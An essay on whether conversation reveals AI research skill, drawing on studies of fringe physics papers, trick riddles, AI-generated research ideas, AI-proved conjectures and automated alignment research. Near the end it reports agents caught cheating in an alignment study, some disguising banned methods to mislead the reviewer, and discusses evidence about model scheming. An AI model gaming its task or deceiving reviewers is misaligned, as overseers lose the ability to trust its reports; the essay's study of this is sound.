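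Collins doesn't think this limitation has to be permanent. He and Thorne can imagine placing a model that understands speech among gravitational-wave physicists, so that it learns from their conversation as he did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacks one too. They are more worried about models that learn continually from everybody's speech, because scientists keep their discussions useful partly by controlling who takes part.

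### Papers that specialists ignore

Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper claiming that detectors like LIGO could not detect gravitational waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the physicists praised the writing, the equations and the figures. The physicists still decided not to study it further.

Collins and Thorne give eight reasons, the first from Collins and the rest from the physicists. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere, and the style of the paper seemed wrong. They had never heard of the journal or the author, or come across this paper or anything like it by him. The author had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited one another. The paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a kind physicists had stopped taking seriously.

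Collins and Thorne say that these criteria are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists learn them by talking to other physicists. This claim seems too strong, since anyone with a database can look up an author's publications or count how often a journal cites itself. Collins and Thorne answer that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, and they wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins often, would fail such a test.

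But the automatic filters on arXiv, the website where physicists post papers before formal publication, would have flagged this paper for a closer look, according to Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) in *A note concerning primary source knowledge*. One filter compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of established research communities, and the other examines how the author uses very common words. In the year to July 2015, the filters flagged 88% of the physics submissions that arXiv went on to reject, excluding those they couldn't process.

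Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves and gamma rays is much better evidence for Collins's view. In 2015 Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, ran it through the filters, which did not flag it. To an outsider it looked like a discovery that might win a Nobel Prize. But when Collins asked specialists about it in the late 1990s, he couldn't find anyone else who had read it.

The physicists ignored Weber's paper because most of them had stopped believing his detection claims around 1975, not because they had found a mistake in it. Knowing to ignore such a paper takes domain-specific discrimination, which Collins felt he was losing by 2015.

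The filters also failed to flag a 1989 paper about signals that detectors in Rome and Maryland had picked up at about the time of a supernova. According to the accepted theory of the detectors' sensitivity, producing those signals would have required 2,400 times the Sun's mass to turn entirely into energy. Specialists had a further reason not to believe the result, because Weber's group ran one detector and the other belonged to his supporters.

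Professional scientists can miss a field's unwritten knowledge too. Reyes-Galindo, who trained as a physicist, and some co-authors cited a 1978 acoustics paper from a highly ranked journal. A senior co-author who had published in acoustics approved the reference, but a referee objected that it came from a "silly polemic" and that citing it might restart the argument. This was only one referee's opinion, but nothing in the 1978 paper would have warned a newcomer, and other researchers had cited it 93 times.

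Relying on published papers without this kind of judgement can be dangerous. In 1999, President Thabo Mbeki urged South African parliamentarians to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, an HIV drug. Some of the papers behind the controversy came from scientists who had once led the field, but specialists no longer took them seriously. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that this led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

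Citation counts don't reliably show whether a paper is sound. By August 2015, Google Scholar listed 2,142 citations of Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which started the MMR vaccine scare. It listed only eight citations of Weber's 1996 paper, three of them by Collins, but many sound papers also have few citations.

This matters for testing an AI's scientific judgement, because public statistics are much easier to collect than specialists' private opinions. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can judge the value of papers in six disciplines. They calculate the correct scores from public data, and citations and journal prestige make up about 45% of each score. A model could do well by predicting which papers become popular, without knowing which ones specialists privately disregard.

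The arXiv test is also limited because its filters only looked for patterns in words and were far less capable than today's language models. A current model may have read about Weber in Collins's books. Collins has written about the case so often that it is no longer a good test of unwritten knowledge. A better test would use papers whose bad reputations nobody has described in print.

### An impossible black hole

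In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins and colleagues falsely told a group of language models that LIGO had detected gravitational waves from a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. They asked the models to write up the finding for a physics journal.

Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that such a heavy black hole would produce waves at too low a frequency for LIGO to detect. A gravitational-wave physicist would presumably have raised both objections.

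The prompt asked for a write-up, though, not an opinion on whether the story was true. The models may have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it because they were trying to be helpful. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports that a later paper by Collins, Thorne and others describes a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. A colleague who did this would be a serious problem in a laboratory, but it is a different fault from not understanding the field.

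Collins wrote the black-hole prompt, although he can't do the physics. Catching the models therefore took only interactional expertise, and a judge like him could have exposed them in an imitation game. The article doesn't name the models, so we can't tell much from it about how a current model would do.

The main experiment in the article used GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Two physicists selected papers from viXra, a website for alternative theories. The team set up one custom version of GPT-5.1 with ten papers about gravitational waves, and another with ten about the fine structure constant. That constant, roughly 1/137, sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but don't know why it has that value.

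The fringe versions answered the physicists' questions fluently but mostly wrongly. When the physicists asked whether the fine structure constant could be derived from the best way to pack objects together, the fringe version answered that it could, while the standard GPT-5.1 answered that there was no theoretical basis for this. The physicists scored the standard version's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, and the fringe answers mostly between 0 and 2. On gravitational waves, the averages were 7.9 and 1.4. The non-physicists on the team said they couldn't have told the difference without help.

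GPT-5.1 was instructed to treat the viXra papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to give references that led back to viXra, so the experiment doesn't show that it can't recognise a fringe paper. A person who followed the same instructions would also have written nonsense. The experiment does show that the quality of the prose reveals little about the quality of the science, and that somebody can easily change what a model presents as accepted knowledge. Choosing the papers for each subject took about ten hours, and writing the instructions took a few more.

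### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also wanted to see how models answer a question that nobody has discussed. They started from the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The accepted answer is that the contestant should switch to B, because the car is in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3.

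In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later, it could answer correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that it had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that its developers had corrected it by hand.

So in April 2025 they tried a new version, in which a few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models, including ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, gave the standard advice to switch. No answer took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one. One person had an even better idea, which was to take the goat that the host had already revealed in box C.

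Fourteen people replied. Collins and Thorne dropped two replies that gave no explanation and two that mainly disputed the original solution. The remaining ten all mentioned that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

The difference is striking, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, which probably encouraged them to look for what had changed. The models got only the new question. In addition, the models' answer is correct if the contestant wants the car, as contestants normally do.

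### Is the written record the only thing that improves?

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because their paper would add the answer to the written record. If a newer model mentions the goat's milk, it's hard to tell whether the answer came from the paper or from better reasoning. They accept that better designs and training can improve models, but they also write that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", and that models fail on new kinds of questions.

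One of their own examples counts against this. Collins tried a version of the puzzle in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone had discussed this version online, and Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how ChatGPT did it.

Mathematics is a much bigger problem for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. AI could not have copied this mathematics from the written record, because nobody had written it yet.

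Collins and Thorne's partial answer is that computers can contribute to "hypernormal" science, in which specialists agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics is like this in one important way, since a computer can check a proof without any information about its author. But with this answer they concede that a model can answer some questions nobody has answered before, so its abilities depend on more than how much people have written about a problem.

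Models from early 2026 still made some of the mistakes that Collins and Thorne describe. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models averaged 85% on the originals and 51% on the altered versions, while people averaged 51% and 81%.

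The models' errors were connected with memorisation. The more of a riddle a model could reproduce from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Collins and Thorne call this kind of error overshadowing. In their example, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive. *BrainBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in models, which tended to recommend walking when asked about taking a car to a nearby car wash.

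Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across both kinds of riddle, so not every model had this weakness. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine models without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the missing trick by letting them work through each riddle before answering.

Later results are better still. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%, against 83.7% for a sample of nine people. The organisers have since crossed out their claim that people beat every model. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models correctly answered 96% to 98% of questions that people find easy. The average fell to 86% when the models had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants. Most of the remaining mistakes involved pictures.

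An alignment researcher therefore can't count on a trick question to expose a current model. But puzzles and proofs contain, at least in principle, everything needed to solve them, whereas domain-specific discrimination depends on facts about particular people. If a researcher's colleagues have stopped trusting his results and nobody has written this down, a model can't deduce it from his papers, however well it reasons.

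### Where alignment researchers talk

Alignment research is a young field whose members disagree about basic questions, so by Collins and Thorne's argument, a model should find it harder to judge than settled physics. But alignment researchers do a lot of their arguing in public. They post unfinished ideas on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and other researchers criticise those ideas in the comments. Gravitational-wave physicists would have had many of these arguments in person or by email. A model trained on the forums can learn a good deal about who disagrees with whom and which ideas people have given up on.

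The forums still leave out some of what researchers think. It is awkward to tell a colleague in public that nobody trusts their experiments, and someone who considers a post worthless often ignores it, as the physicists ignored Weber's paper. A model would have trouble interpreting that silence, because good posts can also go unanswered when people are busy.

Other discussions take place inside AI companies, in meetings and private messages. Staff may know how an unreleased model behaves, which experiments failed, and which test everybody has stopped relying on. Companies keep some of this secret for commercial or security reasons, and some stays private because nobody has time to write it up. Since outsiders can't count private conversations, nobody knows what share of the field's discussion is public. The share is probably higher for theoretical arguments than for the practical details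 of training and testing the newest models.

Many human researchers are outsiders too. A university researcher may know only what is public about a company's failed experiments, so an AI trained on public text could lack the rest and still sound like a normal academic colleague.

A company could also let its own AI read its internal messages. Collins and Thorne treat messages between colleagues as a form of conversation, so the AI would see some of the talk that they say models lack. But this might not be enough. In 2015 Collins had the physicists' emails about their first detection, and he often couldn't tell how seriously to take them because he didn't know the senders. An AI could search years of old messages to find out whose warnings had usually been right, which Collins could hardly have done by hand. It would still miss anything colleagues would say about one another only in person.

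## Does an AI that talks like a researcher also do research?

An AI can learn to talk like a researcher without spending years in the field, so it might be much less capable than an equally fluent person. Experiments with research ideas and simple concepts suggest that this happens. But AI systems have also proved famous mathematical conjectures and then explained the proofs badly.

### Ideas that did worse in practice

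The physicists who scored AI research plans for Liu and colleagues never found out whether the plans would work. Three computer scientists at Stanford, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, paid people to test whether a different set of ideas would work.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) is a study of more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine researchers wrote ideas, an AI system wrote others, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

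In the sequel, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly gave 43 researchers one idea each, on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers didn't know who had written their idea. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours doing so. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know who had written the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

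The average scores, out of 10, were as follows. The "before" scores come from the reviewers of the written ideas.

| | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures until people tried them out, after which they scored lower on all of them. Their scores fell by between one and two points, while the experts' scores hardly changed except for the overall score. The difference between the drops is statistically significant on all four measures.

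The experts' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but the four or five reviews of each project aren't independent. If each project counts once, the lead could be due to chance. So the study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but leaves open whether those ideas were worse than the experts'.

Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if it produced significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects saw, for example, that an AI method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was not much better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

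Six of the AI ideas called for recruiting people, such as native speakers of various languages, to rate a model's output. The researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money, though in at least one case the human raters had been a big part of the idea's appeal. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas than on the human ones, 94 hours against 113, although reviewers rated the quality of the code equally.

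A judge who asked for a research idea in an imitation game would, like the first reviewers, have only a description to go on. Those reviewers' scores were mostly weakly correlated with the scores of the finished projects, so even experienced researchers are bad at predicting from a description whether an idea will work.

We can learn little about current systems from the size of the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and all the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, which Si and colleagues chose because they took few resources to test. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is more recent, but it compares AI ideas as a group with the ideas behind human papers, and an idea can be typical of human research and still fail when tested.

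### Right definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But it failed to write in one, even though it seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

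They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept by asking it to produce an example under certain constraints, edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, and say whether a given example fitted.

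The models failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, since a guesser gets half wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a short exam can work for people and mislead about machines. Let F be all the ways in which people actually understand or misunderstand a concept, and let f* be the correct way. A set of questions S is a good exam, which they call a keystone, if for every f in F:

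f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

No person can answer all the questions in S correctly and still have the concept wrong, because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so asking for either a definition or a haiku would expose the mistake. An AI might misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, and could then answer every question in S correctly but make mistakes elsewhere.

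Judges in an imitation game also assume that a candidate's mistakes will resemble a person's. They know which questions expose a weak student or a bluffing colleague, but an alignment researcher's favourite interview question might be useless on a system with a different pattern of mistakes.

People may have potemkins too. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their test to people for comparison. They argue from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would have avoided the models' mistakes. This seems right about the rhymes, but plenty of people can define a sonnet and still write a bad one, and Collins could discuss gravitational-wave detectors for hours without being able to build any part of one.

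A judge can also ask a respondent to use a concept, since all three tasks fit into a typed conversation. This would catch some potemkins, but perhaps not enough. The researchers simulated a stricter exam that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

Another experiment tested whether each model's answers were consistent. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 was about as bad as the other models at using the concepts, so its low score may only mean that its mistakes were more consistent.

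*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising what a character in a story knows and using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. A model might correctly say, for instance, that a shopper doesn't know her milk has gone off, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On one set of stories, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what characters knew and 27.5% of those about their behaviour. Extra help in the prompt or further training could recover some of the missing ability, so the models were not simply incapable of it.

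*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test of eight models, kept the knowledge that a question required the same while making that knowledge harder to apply. Among three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37% of all failures at the easiest level to 77% at the hardest, while failures of knowledge fell from 42% to 14%. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, the eight models' accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 63% to 94%. So models still sometimes fail to apply knowledge they have, though the best of the eight had nearly overcome this problem on these questions.

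### Proofs of old conjectures

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck, but that it "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". The blogger Willison (2025) quoted this as a sign of how good AI had become. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written paper that proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s.

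The conjecture is about two ways to turn a square grid of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. For a two-by-two matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

In a larger matrix, each product contains one number from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of the products, and the permanent adds them all. A 20-by-20 matrix has more than two billion billion products, but a method taught to first-year students finds the determinant with about 2,700 multiplications, plus some simpler steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the width of the matrix.

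Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's paper proves the permanent needs at least about

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. To see why this settles the question, write any fixed power of n as

n^k = 2^(k log n)

For any k, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, so no fixed power of n is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker bound that also settles the conjecture. Fortnow calls the result the most important of the year so far in computational complexity.

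*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Claude also rewrote the proof as about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Aaronson says this certifies the proof well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

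In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1991 and is roughly that the most extreme focusing of waves can't last. The proof also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, and there was a Lean version the next day.

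These proofs show contributory expertise, however the systems sound in conversation, because proving theorems is mathematicians' work and nobody had proved these before. A system that can't do mathematics would almost never produce 73,000 correct lines by luck, so the likelihood ratio is very high and even one such proof is overwhelming evidence of ability.

The provers may be relevant to chatbots that talk like researchers, because not all of them are specialized tools. OpenAI said that a proof it announced in May, about distances between points, came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from a system trained specifically for mathematics.

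A correct proof doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372, counting 63% of those as fully solved. The model therefore failed to solve most of the problems, but most mathematicians never solve even one like them.

Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. Valiant had to think of the conjecture, and people had to decide which 4,000 problems were worth trying. OpenAI itself calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

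### Good proofs, poor explanations

Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum information, had spent years studying games in which players share quantum particles. He wanted to know how fast their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016 he proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it falls exponentially, which is much faster.

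Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that the proof was correct because it came with a Lean version, but he didn't understand why anyone would have tried this approach. He spent about an hour questioning ChatGPT about it, and was frustrated that it spoke in a "mishmash" of jargon from physicists, operator algebraists and quantum information theorists. He would have had little trouble spotting it in an imitation game. But the ChatGPT he questioned may not have been the system that found the proof, so one system may have done the work and another failed to explain it.

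The written proof had similar faults. It explained the routine parts at length and introduced the crucial step as if it were obvious. Yuen says papers like this normally make him wonder what the authors are trying to hide. That suspicion is sensible with a human paper, but it would have misled him about this one.

Dana Moshkovitz had even more trouble with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even finding an approximately best answer is extremely hard, and she had spent much of her career trying to prove it. Her husband, Aaronson, prints her texts about the paper in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She called it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and found many of the citations irrelevant. This proof also has a Lean certificate. If a stranger had sent her the paper without one, she might reasonably have put it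 aside, as the gravitational-wave physicists did with the paper about LIGO.

The mathematician Melanie Wood had another complaint about the proof that OpenAI announced in May. She told Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that mathematicians had found very similar ideas in the literature that the proof didn't credit. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of those earlier results.

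*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a gap between what models say and what they do on a much simpler task. Models predicted labels for new data and stated the rule they were using. In some cases, the predictions were mostly right but the stated rule did not fit the data.

Other mathematicians have had better conversations with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes their efforts to simplify another of OpenAI's October results, which rules out a strange possibility about prime numbers. Ben Green of Oxford arrived at a particularly elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and claimed no originality for it. Bryce Kerr asks AI for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and returns with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. Moshkovitz also got help from Astra, which collected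 the statements she needed from throughout the badly written proof.

Talking and working are therefore related in AI systems, and newer models have generally become better at both, but the connection differs from the one in people. A human mathematician has to explain ideas to supervisors, students and referees for years, and usually learns the field's language and manners along the way. A developer can train a model to find proofs that a computer accepts, even if no human could follow them, or to give explanations that users like, even if the model can't apply them. So judges can't assume that the human connection also holds for an AI. Someone has to measure how talk and work are related in AI systems, and the result may differ by field and by generation of models.

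### Checking the work without judging the author

Anyone can run Lean on a finished proof without knowing who wrote it or whether the author is reputable or trying to be honest. The specialists who ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper relied on what they knew about Weber. They wouldn't have needed to if he could have sent them something a computer could check.

People still have to check that the Lean version states the right theorem. If the definition of the permanent mistakenly kept the minus signs, Lean could accept a valid proof about the determinant instead. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after OpenAI's October release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This gap matters, but definitions and a statement are usually much shorter than a proof, and specialists can check them without following the argument.

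Mathematicians have to check proofs without Lean versions by reading them, and only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

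Most other fields have nothing like Lean. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of other people's work to check their 43 ideas, and at the rates they paid, the researchers and reviewers cost roughly $120,000. The team had chosen small projects so that researchers could finish them within three months. Testing a proposal for a new kind of gravitational-wave detector might take decades and a few thousand people.

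Even then, the result was a set of opinions. Somebody had to trust that the researchers had written decent code and made fair comparisons, and the reviewers had to decide how much a small improvement mattered. A computer can check a proof because everything it needs is in the text, but most scientific claims also depend on what happened in a laboratory or what will happen when people try something new, and checking the text can't settle that.

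Mathematicians also had a precise question. VP ≠ VNP had meant the same thing for over 40 years, so they knew in advance what would count as success. In many fields, researchers spend much of their time working out what to ask, and they may still disagree about whether an answer is good once they have it.

Lean also can't assess a theorem's importance. Fortnow could rank VP ≠ VNP above the year's other results because he knows what complexity theorists have been trying to do since the 1970s.

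## Which parts of alignment research could a pass vouch for?

Alignment researchers prove some theorems, but a program like Lean can't check most of their work. A pass would be stronger evidence of skill in some kinds of alignment work than in others.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they only check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what he calls normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments or mathematics can usually settle disagreements. Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

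These labels don't depend on how much imagination the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Some findings in alignment research can be checked by experiment. One team found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. Other researchers try to define what an agent is, or work out how an AI might become dangerous, and so far they can mostly only argue about the answers. Questions like these can become testable later. People discussed whether AIs would deceive their trainers long before they had models capable enough to test.

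The table covers six kinds of alignment work.

| Work | Is the product language? | Can people check it? | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments on models | Partly, but also code, data and trained models | Usually, by repeating the experiment | The AI can discuss experiments sensibly |
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes, often by computer | The AI can discuss proofs |
| Conceptual argument | Yes | Only by more argument | The AI can argue as researchers do |
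| Criticising and refereeing proposals | Yes | Partly, if somebody carries out the proposal | The AI raises objections that researchers find reasonable |
| Choosing what to work on | A decision, with reasons | Rarely, because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced | The AI can defend a choice as researchers do |
| Managing projects | Partly | Only after months, and luck affects the result | The AI can follow the specialists' discussions |

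Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating whoever produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations. A pass is evidence about the producer, so people need it most when they can't check the work. But researchers who can't tell whether an argument is right when they read it in a paper probably can't tell in an imitation game either.

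### Experiments with a score

If benchmarks already measure a fault, they can show whether an AI has reduced it, without an imitation game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and a readiness to obey disguised harmful requests.

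Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to two days. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Then it trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other four. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

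share = (result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark got zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

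For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on an extra benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never got to test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. With that many attempts, an agent can manage without much judgement. Suppose that only 2% of its ideas would beat the best human one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

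1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The agents learned from one another's results, so they weren't just guessing, but they relied on the scores to identify good ideas. They also stayed close to familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their attempts were versions of one published approach. Starting them from a human researcher's idea made no difference to how well they did.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a harder test for the AI because it limits how much computation a model can use. The model designs experiments and interprets the results for one of eight problems in AI development, while a separate agent writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same score, although the margin of error runs from slightly more efficient than the experts to more than four times as efficient. So a good model can choose its next experiment well if it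 has a problem and results to learn from.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it got the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

AI systems can therefore already do some alignment research, and they would have shown this even if they couldn't hold a conversation. Talking to them might have been less informative. Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans, for example by disguising a banned method. Chen and colleagues had the agents' code and written reasoning as well as the agents' descriptions of their work, which are all a judge in an imitation game would have had.

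### What the scores leave out

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical work. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute think even this work involves a lot of judgement that nobody can easily check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and what the model's response means. An AI may get these decisions wrong in ways that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. For instance, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

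Somebody also has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. To put invented numbers on this, suppose researchers start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. A model that isn't scheming would always produce the reassuring result in each paper, and a scheming model would produce it half the time. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to:

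(½)¹⁰ ÷ [(½)¹⁰ + 1] ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how models behave. It has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the reassuring results every time. The probability of scheming is now:

[0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1] ÷ [0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1 + 1] ≈ 9%

The risk is about 90 times higher, even if none of the papers has a mistake in its experiment. No benchmark would reveal this, so someone has to notice that the papers share an assumption and judge how likely it is to be wrong.

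Theorems can have a similar gap. A mathematician might prove that every agent of a certain type is safe, and Lean could confirm the proof, but people would still have to argue about whether real AI systems are of that type.

Carlsmith agrees that arguing that a system is safe is partly conceptual work. He hopes that huge amounts of automated empirical research would make conceptual work easier to evaluate. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. If a supervision method worked in this test, people would have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

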